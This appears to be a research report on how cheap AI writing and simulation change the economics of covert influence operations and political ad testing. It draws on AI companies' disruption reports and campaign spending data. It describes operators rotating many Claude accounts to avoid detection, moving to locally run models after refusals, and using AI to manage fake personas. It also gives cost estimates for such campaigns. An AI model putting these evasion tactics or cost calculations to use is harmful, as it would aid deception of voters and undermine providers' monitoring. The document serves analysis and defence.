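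The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, made it public in April 2025, and complained to the university. Reddit said that its own systems had detected many of the accounts. It banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

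## What do covert influence operations gain from cheap messages and tests?

AI makes writing messages much cheaper, but writing may be a small part of a covert influence operation's costs. A campaign can buy ads under its own name, but a covert operator needs accounts that pass for ordinary people or news outlets, ways to hide who runs them, and replacements when a platform removes them. The Zurich researchers had already collected their data when Reddit banned their accounts, but an influence operation has to keep going after a ban. US law bars foreign nationals from paying for election ads, and a foreign government that wanted a survey panel would have to hire one through a front.

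### Writing ten million posts

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much an operator saves by having a model write short social media posts. Musser put wages at $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output at 5 to 25 posts an hour, based on job adverts and news reports about Russian "troll farms", offices where paid staff post under false names. Averaged over those ranges, a post written by hand costs 44 cents. In 2023 a commercial model could generate one for less than a quarter of a cent.

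Musser assumed that most operators would still pay someone to check each draft. Let w be the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person writes in an hour, and c the cost of generating a draft. A reviewer works α times as fast as a writer, and a share p of the drafts are usable, perhaps after light editing. The model saves money if

(w/(αL) + c) / p < w/L.

The bracketed term is the cost of generating and checking one draft, and dividing it by p adds the cost of the rejected drafts. Because c is tiny, the condition is roughly p > 1/α. A reviewer four times as fast as a writer can therefore reject three out of four drafts and still break even. Musser had no measurements of α for propaganda, so the simulations used values between 2 and 10, a range based on studies of programmers working with AI. On average, the model began to save money when 25 percent of its drafts were usable, and in 95 percent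 of the simulations this threshold fell between 12 and 51 percent.

If three quarters of the drafts are usable, the operator saves about two thirds of its writing costs, or $3 million over ten million posts. Wages and speed are so uncertain that the saving could be anywhere from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Few operations post enough to save that much. Only three countries had passed ten million posts in the data Twitter released, covering 2018 to 2021, on government-linked accounts it had removed.

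Cheaper models would change these results very little. This report's own recalculation keeps Musser's ranges but makes the model free, which gives the most that any price cut since 2023 could save. The break-even point falls from 25 to 20 percent, and the saving when three quarters of the drafts are usable rises from 67 to 73 percent. The remaining cost is all reviewers' time. An operator could avoid that cost too by publishing drafts unchecked, but it would then publish the model's mistakes as well.

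Musser also asked whether AI companies could deter propagandists by monitoring their models and banning offenders. Each ban takes up half an hour to two hours of the operator's staff time, which costs $6.84 on average. If the only alternative is writing by hand, a company would have to catch about 4 percent of drafts to make its model not worth using. But an operator can instead run an open model on its own computers, where the developer can't monitor it. If the open model is 90 percent as reliable, monitoring the commercial one adds less than $250,000 to the operator's costs over ten million posts, because the operator switches once the bans become more expensive than that.

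A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) fits this prediction. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports mentioned locally run Chinese models.

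Other operators have kept using commercial models even though open ones were available. One in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. Monitoring can also expose the rest of an operation, a benefit that Musser's model leaves out. OpenAI investigated AI-written social media posts and found a fake think tank that Russian operators were promoting, though most of the think tank's own content did not come from ChatGPT.

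### The cost of accounts

Musser models only the cost of writing and notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more. A rough calculation, also original to this report, compares the two costs. It assumes that each post gets ten views and that each account posts 20 times a day, the quota in one set of instructions that OpenAI found. It also assumes that the platform removes each account after three days and that replacing it costs $6.84, the figure Musser assumed for a banned AI account. Finally, it assumes that the language model is free and that three quarters of its drafts are usable.

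| How the operator writes posts | Writing, per thousand views | Accounts, per thousand views | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $44 | $11 | $55 |
| AI drafts, checked by a person | $12 | $11 | $23 |
| AI drafts, unchecked | $0 | $11 | $11 |

For comparison, the earlier estimates for video ads ranged from $2.70 to $50 per thousand views, though a view of a short comment is probably worth less than one of a video. AI cuts the covert operator's cost by more than half, but a larger audience would cut it further. If each handwritten post got 100 views instead of ten, the total would be about $5.50, half of what it would be if writing were free and each post got ten views.

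The result depends heavily on how long accounts survive. If they last a month, their cost falls to about $1 per thousand views, and using unchecked AI writing cuts the total from $45 to $1. Cheap writing is therefore most valuable where platforms are slow to remove fake accounts. Accounts may cost more than $6.84, since the operator may need phone numbers and a believable history for each one. AI can also reduce some of these costs. In one case below, the operators used Claude to build the software that managed about a thousand accounts.

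### A Russian site before and after AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied how a Russian influence operation used cheaper writing on DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet. The site at first copied articles from other sites, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with its own. On 20 September 2023 it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles. The researchers could date the change because the operators had accidentally published some of the model's notes about its instructions.

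The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it switched to AI, and they covered a wider range of topics. Wack and colleagues used an earlier busy period as the baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the increase. They can't rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, changed at the same time.

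They also tested whether the AI articles were less persuasive. In a survey experiment, 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' claims. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error, and people found the site equally credible. That margin mainly reflects the number of readers, and with only ten articles from each period, the result may not hold for the thousands of others.

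The savings were probably smaller than Musser's model implies, because copying an article was already almost free. But AI let the operators rewrite stories from mainstream outlets with a political slant, and the rewritten text was harder to trace by searching for a matching phrase. The fake think tank still relied on copying in 2026. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the think tank's site, 34 came from elsewhere, some with the wrong author's name attached.

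Wack and colleagues did not measure whether more people read DC Weekly after the switch. The site's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media, including members of the US Congress. The researchers think the everyday articles mostly served to make the site look real enough to carry stories like that one. If so, the 2.4-fold increase was mainly in these supporting articles.

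### Large output, small audiences

The AI companies' own investigations cover many more operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's cases include a Chinese campaign, described in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and the fake think tank described in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

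| Operation | Output | Audience that investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little engagement from real people |
| Turkish company's platform aimed at Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake X accounts | No sign of spread to real communities |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | No sign of reach beyond a set of video channels and accounts |
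| Chinese campaign against Takaichi | Almost 200 accounts removed within days | At most 108 views for a meme and 4 for a video |
| Fake Argentine news pages on Facebook | News articles and batches of comments | A few hundred followers per page, fewer than ten reactions to a typical post |
| Chinese comments about US data centres | Comments and images on X | Little or no engagement |
| Russian promotion of a fake think tank | Posts on five platforms | Few views per post, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each of several Telegram channels |

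Nothing in the table suggests that more output brings more readers. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak in 2016, and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. The French agency's sites published as much as about nine weeks of Russian output at that rate, but reached almost nobody. The 126 million figure measures only exposure, and Musser cites research suggesting that exposure to such operations has had relatively small effects on attitudes and behaviour.

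The operations that reached people mostly used outlets that already had an audience. Anthropic found that the widest real reach came through state media, including radio and global television. In the Central African Republic, for instance, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material that a local radio station broadcast every day. Another Russian operation placed articles on African news websites under the name of an academic who doesn't appear to exist. OpenAI found that byline on 53 articles, while the operation's largest Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers.

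The best comparison comes from Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The first tweet got more than 2,600 times as many views as the second but less than four times as many per follower, so most of the difference came from the accounts rather than the text.

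Some operators may be able to make money without persuading anyone. The Malaysian platform's dashboard counted likes and views that its own fake accounts had produced, and one request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. A client who sees only the totals can't tell whether any of them came from voters. If clients pay for volume, AI lets the contractor produce it more cheaply and keep the difference.

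The case for expecting little influence is weaker than the table suggests. AI companies see only the operations that use their models, and they report the ones they catch, often before those operations have had time to build an audience. Operations that run open models or avoid detection are missing, and they may be more competent. The companies also have an interest in showing that their safeguards work, and OpenAI has a further interest in the data centre case because it needs data centres.

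### No sign of a proper experiment

There is no evidence in any of these cases that an operator randomly assigned messages to people and compared the results. The closest example is an internal report that one of the Chinese operators uploaded to ChatGPT. It recommended using ordinary posts and Facebook ads together, with "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences". OpenAI describes no results or control group, and the campaign's posts got little or no engagement.

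DC Weekly's operators had a model score articles from other outlets, presumably to decide which to rewrite. In the scores that leaked, a story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency and another about a threat to police officers both got 75. The model rated how important the news was, which is at best a guess about what readers would find persuasive.

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a more ambitious effort. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the company seems to be using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Its "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates fake personas, according to a discussion on Lawfare. The documents may exaggerate what the system can do, and profiling people doesn't test whether messages persuade them. In most of the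 experiments described earlier, messages tailored to personal data changed opinions no more than generic ones did.

Cost is unlikely to stop operators from testing. At the prices used earlier, comparing twelve policy messages on 1,900 people costs less than $5,000. The Rybar-linked user worked on a proposal with an annual budget of up to $600,000. Operators may be testing in ways that outsiders can't see, since a survey leaves no trace in an AI company's records. They may also have little reason to test if their managers judge them by the number of posts.

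Operators who compare view counts on social media will learn very little about their messages, because the counts mostly reflect who posted the messages, as with Rybar's tweets. Braun and Schwartz found a milder version of this problem in platforms' A/B tests.

### Agents that learn from feedback

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) drew on a 2021 workshop of 30 experts for *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They predicted that language models would make it cheaper to test messages across platforms, and that propagandists might train models on engagement data. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could combine the two. A network of agents could post many versions of a claim, track which ones people share, and write more like them. That would be a crude adaptive field experiment, run without paying a survey panel.

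Parts of such a system already exist. Candid.Technology describes an operation with more than 100 fake personas in which Claude decided when each account should comment on, like or share a post. AI CERTs, a commercial site, reports a simulation at the University of Southern California in which agents told only to support a candidate worked out how to coordinate. A simulation can't show whether real people would believe the agents. CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, a study of Iranian messages on the social network Bluesky, argues that AI is making disinformation campaigns larger and quicker to revise their material.

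False stories may also suit this approach better than political ads. Most go nowhere, but a few, like the yacht story, spread widely, so operators benefit from trying many cheap ones, as in the earlier example where one ad in fifty was exceptional. The Russian operation known as Storm-1516 seems to work similarly. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reports that it made false claims about three Senate Democrats before the midterms, and that allies of Donald Trump had repeated its earlier fakes. When a popular politician repeats a story, the operator reaches that politician's audience without paying for it.

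Sceptics think that audiences and distribution will remain the main constraint. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told WPTV that AI gave operators "new tools to do the same old job". Recorded Future (2026), a security company, similarly concluded that AI had improved the Iranian government's tactics but had not fundamentally changed its strategy. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question. Goldstein and colleagues listed four things that an operation needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the output, and an audience that the output affects. AI has mostly supplied the model and the access, rather than the distribution or the audience.

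For most of the networks in the table, the sceptics have the better argument, because the posts get too little feedback for agents to learn from. In the earlier example, telling two similar click rates apart took about 110,000 views of each version. At ten views per post, an operator would have to publish each version 11,000 times. Investigators have often found operations through repeated text, so such a test would undo one of the main advantages of having AI write every post differently. An extremely successful story would stand out after far fewer views, but it would still need some viewers.

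Learning from feedback would most help operations that already have an audience. Rybar and the Russian state broadcasters could find out in an afternoon which of several versions of a story gets the most clicks and shares, without needing to hide the accounts that posted them.

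## Who can run such experiments now, and who could by 2030?

### AI in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent $187 million showing AI-made ads during the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. That was still less than 2 percent of the $11.6 billion in political advertising that TV Technology's *2026 Election Cycle to Hit Record $11.6 Billion Ad Spend* projected for the whole cycle. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party made 90 percent of the AI-made ads.

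The most detailed count of AI-made political ads comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. Its researchers search for ads with an AI disclaimer, follow news reports, and look for AI visuals themselves. By May they had found 33 ads with about $20 million in spending, and by early September 164 ads with just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026)). By 11 October the count was 220 ads and $137 million, with Republicans responsible for 81 percent of the ads and 88 percent of the spending (Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026)). The group calls its figures an undercount, because nobody can reliably spot AI in an ad that doesn't disclose it, and more than 70 percent of the ads it found had no disclosure.

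By October, spending averaged more than $600,000 per AI-made ad. Campaigns were apparently using AI to produce a few ads cheaply, not to run hundreds of variants. But the count can't show how many ads they tested, because a campaign that made 20 ads, tested them all and aired the best would look the same as one that made a single ad and aired it untested.

Other evidence suggests that testing was not the main use. In March 2026 the American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 213 of its members for *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026). Asked for the most valuable ways AI had helped them, 38 percent chose drafting proposals and other internal material, and 16 percent chose creating videos, graphics or ad copy, but testing ads was not among the options. In a separate question, 80 percent considered it ethical to test and optimise ads with AI trained on past campaign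 data, so ethical objections are unlikely to be the obstacle to testing.

Some Republican campaigns used AI to follow public opinion. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes EyesOver, a program that scans social media for changes in sentiment, and quotes a strategist who called it "crazy accurate at predicting trends". But tracking trends doesn't measure treatment effects, because a candidate's support can rise in the week an ad runs for reasons unrelated to the ad. There have been randomized trials of AI-made content, including a series that a funder of progressive campaign technology ran before the 2024 election (Higher Ground Labs' *AI and Political Ad Content*).

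Campaigns also used chatbots to text voters. A person usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One vendor, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations by the summer, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. That is about one conversation per hundred texts. Chen and colleagues got a similar rate, one per 113 people, from Meta ads offering a gift card. Assuming a text costs 3 cents, each of the vendor's conversations cost $2.50 to $3.75. Chen and colleagues paid $2.39 to $3.68, so the two recruitment methods seem to cost about the same.

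The election results can't establish whether AI-generated ads swayed voters. The Republicans' heavy losses led to the verdict that they didn't, which may be right and is the headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. James Talarico, one of the candidates whom opponents most often imitated with AI, won the Senate race in Texas. But at $200 per vote, the rough price of persuasion by television, $187 million would have won only about 935,000 votes nationwide. If AI ads were a fifth less persuasive than the human-made ads they replaced, the difference would be 187,000 votes, spread over dozens of contests in a year when many other things hurt Republicans. Only an experiment could detect that difference. Republican strategists told Javaid they still had a lot to try.

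### The same experiment for five kinds of sender

Suppose a sender makes 20 thirty-second video ads for a candidate, tests each on 5,000 people (100,000 in total), and then pays for ten million views of the ad that performs best. If the ads vary as much as those in the 2020 races below the presidency, the chosen ad's expected effect in a survey is 1.67 points, compared with 1.18 for an average ad.

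The table gives this report's own calculation of what this would cost different senders. As in earlier sections, the assumed costs are $15,000 for a human-made ad, $2.50 for a survey respondent and $50 for a thousand views in election season. The assumed cost of an AI-made ad is $1,000, nearly all of it to pay someone to direct, check and edit it, or $50 if that person works unpaid.

| Sender | Making 20 ads | Testing | Ten million views | Total |
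|---|---|---|---|---|
| National campaign, human-made ads | $300,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $1,050,000 |
| National campaign, AI-made ads | $20,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $770,000 |
| Small campaign or advocacy group | $20,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $770,000 |
| Individual working unpaid | $1,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $751,000 |
| State with its own broadcaster | $20,000 | $250,000 | – | $270,000 |
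| Social media platform | $20,000 | – | – | $20,000 |

AI cuts the national campaign's bill by 27 percent. Owning an audience cuts it much further.

A platform that experiments on its own users gives up ad space it could have sold. If one viewer in 20 answers a one-question poll, finding 100,000 respondents takes two million views. Including the ten million views for the winning ad, the platform forgoes about $600,000 at election-season prices, or about $32,000 at the lowest price Google quotes. It also gets the best feedback of any sender, because it can assign ads properly at random, which its advertisers can't, and can poll the same users again a month later. An AI company that slants its chatbot's answers gives up no ad space, but it risks losing users. Users in Velez and colleagues' experiment noticed even a mild bias.

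For a national campaign, the cost of the experiment is small. Advertisers spent over $112 million on the Texas Senate race between 8 and 27 September, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026). Making and testing 20 AI ads would have cost a quarter of one percent of that. Most of the Texas money came from outside groups, while the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, spent almost nothing on ads, so the organisation that needs the test results may be one of those groups rather than his campaign. Getting feedback is a bigger problem than money. Broadcast television takes 48 percent of political ad spending but doesn't show how individual viewers reacted, so a survey is still the campaign's best source of information.

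Small campaigns and advocacy groups pay the same prices but have perhaps a thousandth of the money. A group with $10,000 can now afford the 20 ads if its own staff make them, but it can't pay for the survey. It may have a mailing list of a few thousand supporters on whom it can test appeals for money and signatures, but it would learn little from them about people who disagree.

Any state can afford the $250,000 survey, but states vary more than the other senders in how they can reach people. A government can advertise openly. The Wesleyan Media Project counted $3.5 million in US government spending on ads praising the Trump administration. A government that controls a broadcaster can reach millions of people at no extra cost. A state that wants to hide its role has to pay for fake accounts, and so far the people running them seem to learn mostly from view counts.

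An individual can now produce almost any content a campaign can, but usually has no audience. Someone with a million followers is closer to a small broadcaster. They can post several versions of a message and see which one spreads, but they can't tell from this which one changes minds.

### Where prices have been heading

Model prices have fallen faster than the price of any other input. The median price of a million tokens, the word fragments by which companies bill for text, fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026, or by a factor of about four a year, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

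They also found that the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, because those models are larger and reason at greater length. A campaign that insisted on the best model might therefore see its costs rise. If Chen and colleagues' 5 cents per conversation in early 2025 tripled every year, a conversation would cost about $12 in 2030, several times as much as finding someone for the chatbot to talk to. Such an increase is unlikely, since a chatbot that replies to a text within seconds can't reason for long, and the largest commercial models were not clearly more persuasive than smaller ones in the British trials. A conversation of the same quality as in 2025 would cost far less than a cent in 2030.

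Video generation is also getting cheaper. In September 2025 Google cut the price of its Veo 3 model from 75 cents to 40 cents per second, so a thirty-second take costs $12 and twenty discarded takes would cost only $240. Most of the remaining cost is human work, such as choosing the takes, checking the claims and getting a lawyer's approval, and the cost of that work will fall more slowly than the price of the model.

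The price of a survey respondent hasn't fallen with the price of computing. Hewitt and colleagues used a rough figure of $2.50 from practitioners, and Chen and colleagues paid $2.39 in 2025 for a person to hold a conversation. Wages and identity checks to screen out AI agents will probably push the price up.

Ad prices are also more likely to rise than fall. AdImpact raised its spending projections for the 2026 cycle by 6 percent for broadcast television, 8 percent for internet-connected television and 9 percent for digital platforms. It expected redistricting to leave fewer competitive seats, with more money concentrated on each (TV Technology). Higher spending on ads for the same viewers should raise the price of reaching them. AI might raise prices further, since campaigns that save on production can spend the savings on airtime. Growth in streaming would push prices down by creating more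 ad space.

The accuracy of simulated respondents is the hardest input to forecast, because nobody has measured how well a model ranks a candidate's ads. But a simulation would not have to be very accurate to match a survey. With 5,000 people per ad, the sampling error in each survey result is 0.71 points, larger than the 0.47-point spread of true effects, so the results have a correlation of just 0.55 with the true effects. A simulation with the same correlation would choose equally good ads without interviewing anyone, and would pick the better of two ads about 69 percent of the time.

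A less accurate simulation can still reduce the number of interviews. To choose as well as it would with the full survey, a campaign needs to interview about 78,000 people if the simulation's correlation with the true effects is 0.3, 43,000 if it is 0.45, and 25,000 if it is 0.5. The number falls faster as the correlation approaches 0.55, so a modest improvement in accuracy could cut the cost sharply.

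### A forecast to 2030

The following is this report's own forecast, in 2026 dollars, of the cost of the experiment above for a national campaign that uses AI-made ads. "Low" and "high" refer to cost, so the low case assumes accurate simulations and cheap ads.

| Input | 2026 | 2028 (low, central, high) | 2030 (low, central, high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making one ad | $1,000 | $200, $500, $1,000 | $50, $250, $1,000 |
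| One survey respondent | $2.50 | $2.50, $3.00, $4.00 | $2.50, $3.50, $5.00 |
| Simulation's correlation with true effects | 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0 | 0.55, 0.45, 0 |
| A thousand views | $50 | $40, $55, $65 | $35, $60, $80 |

We set the 2026 correlation to zero because no campaign could yet justify relying on a simulation, though existing models may achieve a higher correlation. In the high case, the price per respondent doubles, as considered earlier, because panels have to verify that everyone is human.

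| Year and case | Making and testing | Ten million views | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $270,000 | $500,000 | $770,000 |
| 2028, low | $65,000 | $400,000 | $465,000 |
| 2028, central | $243,000 | $550,000 | $793,000 |
| 2028, high | $420,000 | $650,000 | $1,070,000 |
| 2030, low | $1,000 | $350,000 | $351,000 |
| 2030, central | $154,000 | $600,000 | $754,000 |
| 2030, high | $520,000 | $800,000 | $1,320,000 |

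In the central case, making and testing the ads gets 43 percent cheaper by 2030, but higher airtime prices cancel nearly all of the saving. In the low case, the experiment itself costs about as much as a laptop. Generating 20,000 simulated answers of 2,000 tokens each with a model would cost about $20 at today's median price.

Of the 2030 inputs, the price of views affects the total most. Moving it from its low to its high value, with the other inputs at their central values, changes the total by $450,000. Doing the same for the accuracy of simulations changes the total by $350,000, for the price of a respondent by $106,000, and for the price of making an ad by $19,000. The price of views matters most only because this campaign buys ten million views. For a sender who buys fewer than about eight million, the accuracy of simulations matters more.

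There is perhaps a one in four chance that simulations will be able to replace the survey completely by 2030. The main reason for optimism is how much a small model improved at choosing between headlines after training on past clicks. But the best archive of political ads is far smaller and noisier than the headline data, and what persuades voters seems to change from one election to the next, so a model trained on data from 2028 might be wrong about 2030. General progress in AI could make up for some of the missing data, but training on older ads won't reveal an ad's effect if that effect depends on events in the final month of the campaign.

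Campaigns can already save more than the central forecast predicts. With good baseline questions, one respondent provides as much information as four would without them, which would cut today's $250,000 survey to about $62,500 for the same accuracy. These questions also raise the standard for simulations. If a campaign asked them and still spent the full $250,000, its results would have a correlation of 0.80 with the true effects, and a simulation would have to match that to replace the survey without losing accuracy.

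### How earlier forecasts turned out

After the 2024 elections, Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. Meta had an interest in that conclusion, but the Wesleyan researchers, who had none, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in 2024 campaigns. Many forecasters had expected AI to disrupt those elections. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious global risk for the next two years, citing AI and the year's many elections.

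Campaigns adopted the technology later than those forecasts predicted. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that campaigns adopt new tools slowly because they worry about ethics and their own voters' reactions. Two years later, spending was in nine figures. A forecast that extended the 2024 numbers would have been much less accurate than one that was two years early. The central forecast above could be wrong in the same way, since it assumes that campaigns will keep relying mainly on surveys through 2028.

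In June 2026, Higher Ground Labs wrote in a review of California's primary that the midterms were "shaping up to be the first true AI election in American politics" (*A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026)). This is correct if it means that campaigns used AI every day, since 57 percent of respondents in the consultants' survey used it daily, up from 34 percent a year earlier. There is no evidence that AI decided contests.

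Javaid (2026) predicts in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies gathered in this cycle will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. Most experiments have found little benefit in tailoring messages to personal data, so better profiles may not persuade many more people. The conversations themselves could be more valuable. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations, and Vector Political alone had about half that many by the summer. But Hackenburg's trials also had a control group and opinion ratings from before and after each conversation. A company that has only logs of text messages can learn what kept people talking, but not what changed their minds.

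Campaigns could fix this cheaply by asking the same question at the start and end of each conversation and again a few weeks later, and by choosing some voters at random not to contact. A vendor that did so for a hundred campaigns would have a better archive than any university. NPR reported that Convos, another texting company, aimed to work with more than a hundred campaigns in 2026 and had reached about half that number by the summer. If one of these companies has such an archive by 2028, the low case becomes much more likely.

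### Do cheap tools favour small senders or rich ones?

There is good evidence that AI lets small campaigns do things they could not afford before. During the California primary, a congressional campaign with two engineers built its own software for canvassing, phone calls and events. Its volunteers knocked on more than 500,000 doors, and the campaign made 1.5 million calls at about a quarter of the usual cost per call. Higher Ground Labs says this was impossible on such a budget two years earlier, but it invests in campaign technology and wants progressives to adopt it, so it has reason to report successes. The example still matters because AI reduced the cost of delivering messages as well as writing them. However, the number of calls doesn't measure how many people answered or changed their minds.

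Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to restrict data centres. Parsi's campaign still used chatbots to text voters because it concluded that they would help more people feel heard (CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). A long-shot candidate with few volunteers gains more from such a tool than a well-staffed candidate does.

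Large firms are nevertheless adopting AI faster. In AAPC's survey, 61 percent of consultants at firms with more than 25 employees had paid for enterprise or custom tools, compared with 14 percent at firms with five or fewer. Consultants at the large firms were also more likely to have experience with AI agents, 49 percent to 33, but chance could explain that gap. Seventy-two percent of those at large firms expected to use AI significantly more in 2026 than in 2024, compared with 44 percent at the smallest.

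Whether a small sender should test its messages depends on what it is trying to change. A group with $10,000 might write 12 messages for free and spend $1,000 testing them on 400 people. If it is supporting a candidate, and its messages vary in effectiveness as much as ads did in 2020, the best-testing message will be only about 3.5 percent better than average. The test uses 10 percent of the budget, so the group would do better to skip it and buy more views. A large campaign can justify testing the same messages because it spreads the cost over millions of views.

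If the group is campaigning on a policy, the same test may be worthwhile. If its messages had the same average effect and spread as the 720 machine-written ones, the winner would be about 35 percent better than average. After paying for the test, the group would persuade about 21 percent more people than if it had spent everything on delivering an average message. But if half of that spread came from incoherent messages, the test would not quite pay for itself.

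Accurate simulations would help small candidate campaigns most. If simulated results had a correlation of 0.55 with real ones, a campaign with $10,000 could spend about $20 to choose an ad 41 percent better than average, an improvement that now costs $250,000 in interviews. A national campaign would save that $250,000, but this is a very small part of its budget. The two campaigns would then have equally good ads, but the national campaign would get ten million views, about 50 times as many as the small one.

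Cheap tools can therefore let small senders in while rich ones stay ahead, because the tools narrow the gap in message quality but not in airtime. In a Senate race where advertisers spend $112 million in three weeks, a better ad seen 200,000 times makes no difference. In a county election or a ballot measure with little advertising, a small sender may face no opposing ads, and voters start with weaker opinions. The arrival of new senders should be noticeable in those contests before it is in national ones.

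### Rules that raise the price

American rules mostly require disclosure, and only in some places. At least 29 states prohibit or restrict AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, but no federal rule requires a disclaimer. NPR reports that North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first text that they are talking to a virtual assistant. Adding a disclaimer costs almost nothing, but it could raise the cost per persuaded voter if it made people less willing to reply. Labeling a message as AI-written doesn't by itself seem to make it less persuasive. Most consultants in AAPC's survey knew about state disclosure rules but had not changed how they worked.

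The European Union went much further. Its Regulation on the Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising, in full force since October 2025, requires every political ad to carry a label and a notice stating who paid for it, how much, and whether the advertiser targeted it. Advertisers can use personal data to target online ads only if people have separately consented to its use for political advertising, and can't build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. In the three months before an election, sponsors from outside the EU can't buy political ads. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's annual turnover.

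A large party can hire someone to handle the paperwork required by the EU's regulation on political ads, but for a small group this fixed cost may be more than it planned to spend on ads. The regulation affected prices most through Google and Meta, which decided that complying was not worth the trouble and stopped selling political ads in the EU before the rules took full effect. Meta's ban also covers ads about social issues, so it affects charities and pressure groups as well as parties.

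This took away the cheapest form of paid delivery, along with the platforms' testing tools. A party can still run a survey experiment, and respondents still cost $2.50 each. To reach voters with the winning message, it has to buy television, posters or mail where national law allows them, pay influencers, or hope that its ordinary posts spread. Small groups that could once spend $200 on Facebook ads can't buy television in such small amounts. Large parties, established broadcasters and politicians who already have followers lose much less.

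The ban on paid ads doesn't apply to ordinary posts, which most covert operators already use. It raises the cost of views for honest competitors but not for networks of fake accounts. Under the EU's ad rules, foreign sponsors can no longer buy ads openly on the largest platforms. Whether this reduces covert influence overall depends on how quickly the platforms find and remove fake accounts.

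## Which signs would show a dangerous capability?

AI companies disagree about whether persuasion is a danger they should test for before releasing a model. OpenAI dropped it from its safety framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for it five months later. The tests in use mostly measure how a model affects people who have agreed to listen, so they can't show whether a covert operator could reach anyone.

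### What developers and regulators measure now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded persuasion by comparing models with human persuaders. A low-risk model could write content about as convincing as a poor-quality article. A medium-risk model could match a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A high-risk model could match a "country-wide change agent", and a critical-risk model could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could make persuasive content up to its own level nearly free to produce.

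The upper grades in OpenAI's definition would be hard to apply today. Models out-persuade elite debaters in text conversations, which puts them well above a randomly chosen person. But a person who can change a whole country has followers and airtime as well as good arguments, and the definition includes no test for when a model has equivalent influence.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. It now relies on rules against using its products for political campaigning and on investigations of influence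 operations. Persuasion is also not among its research categories, which cover risks that don't yet meet the criteria.

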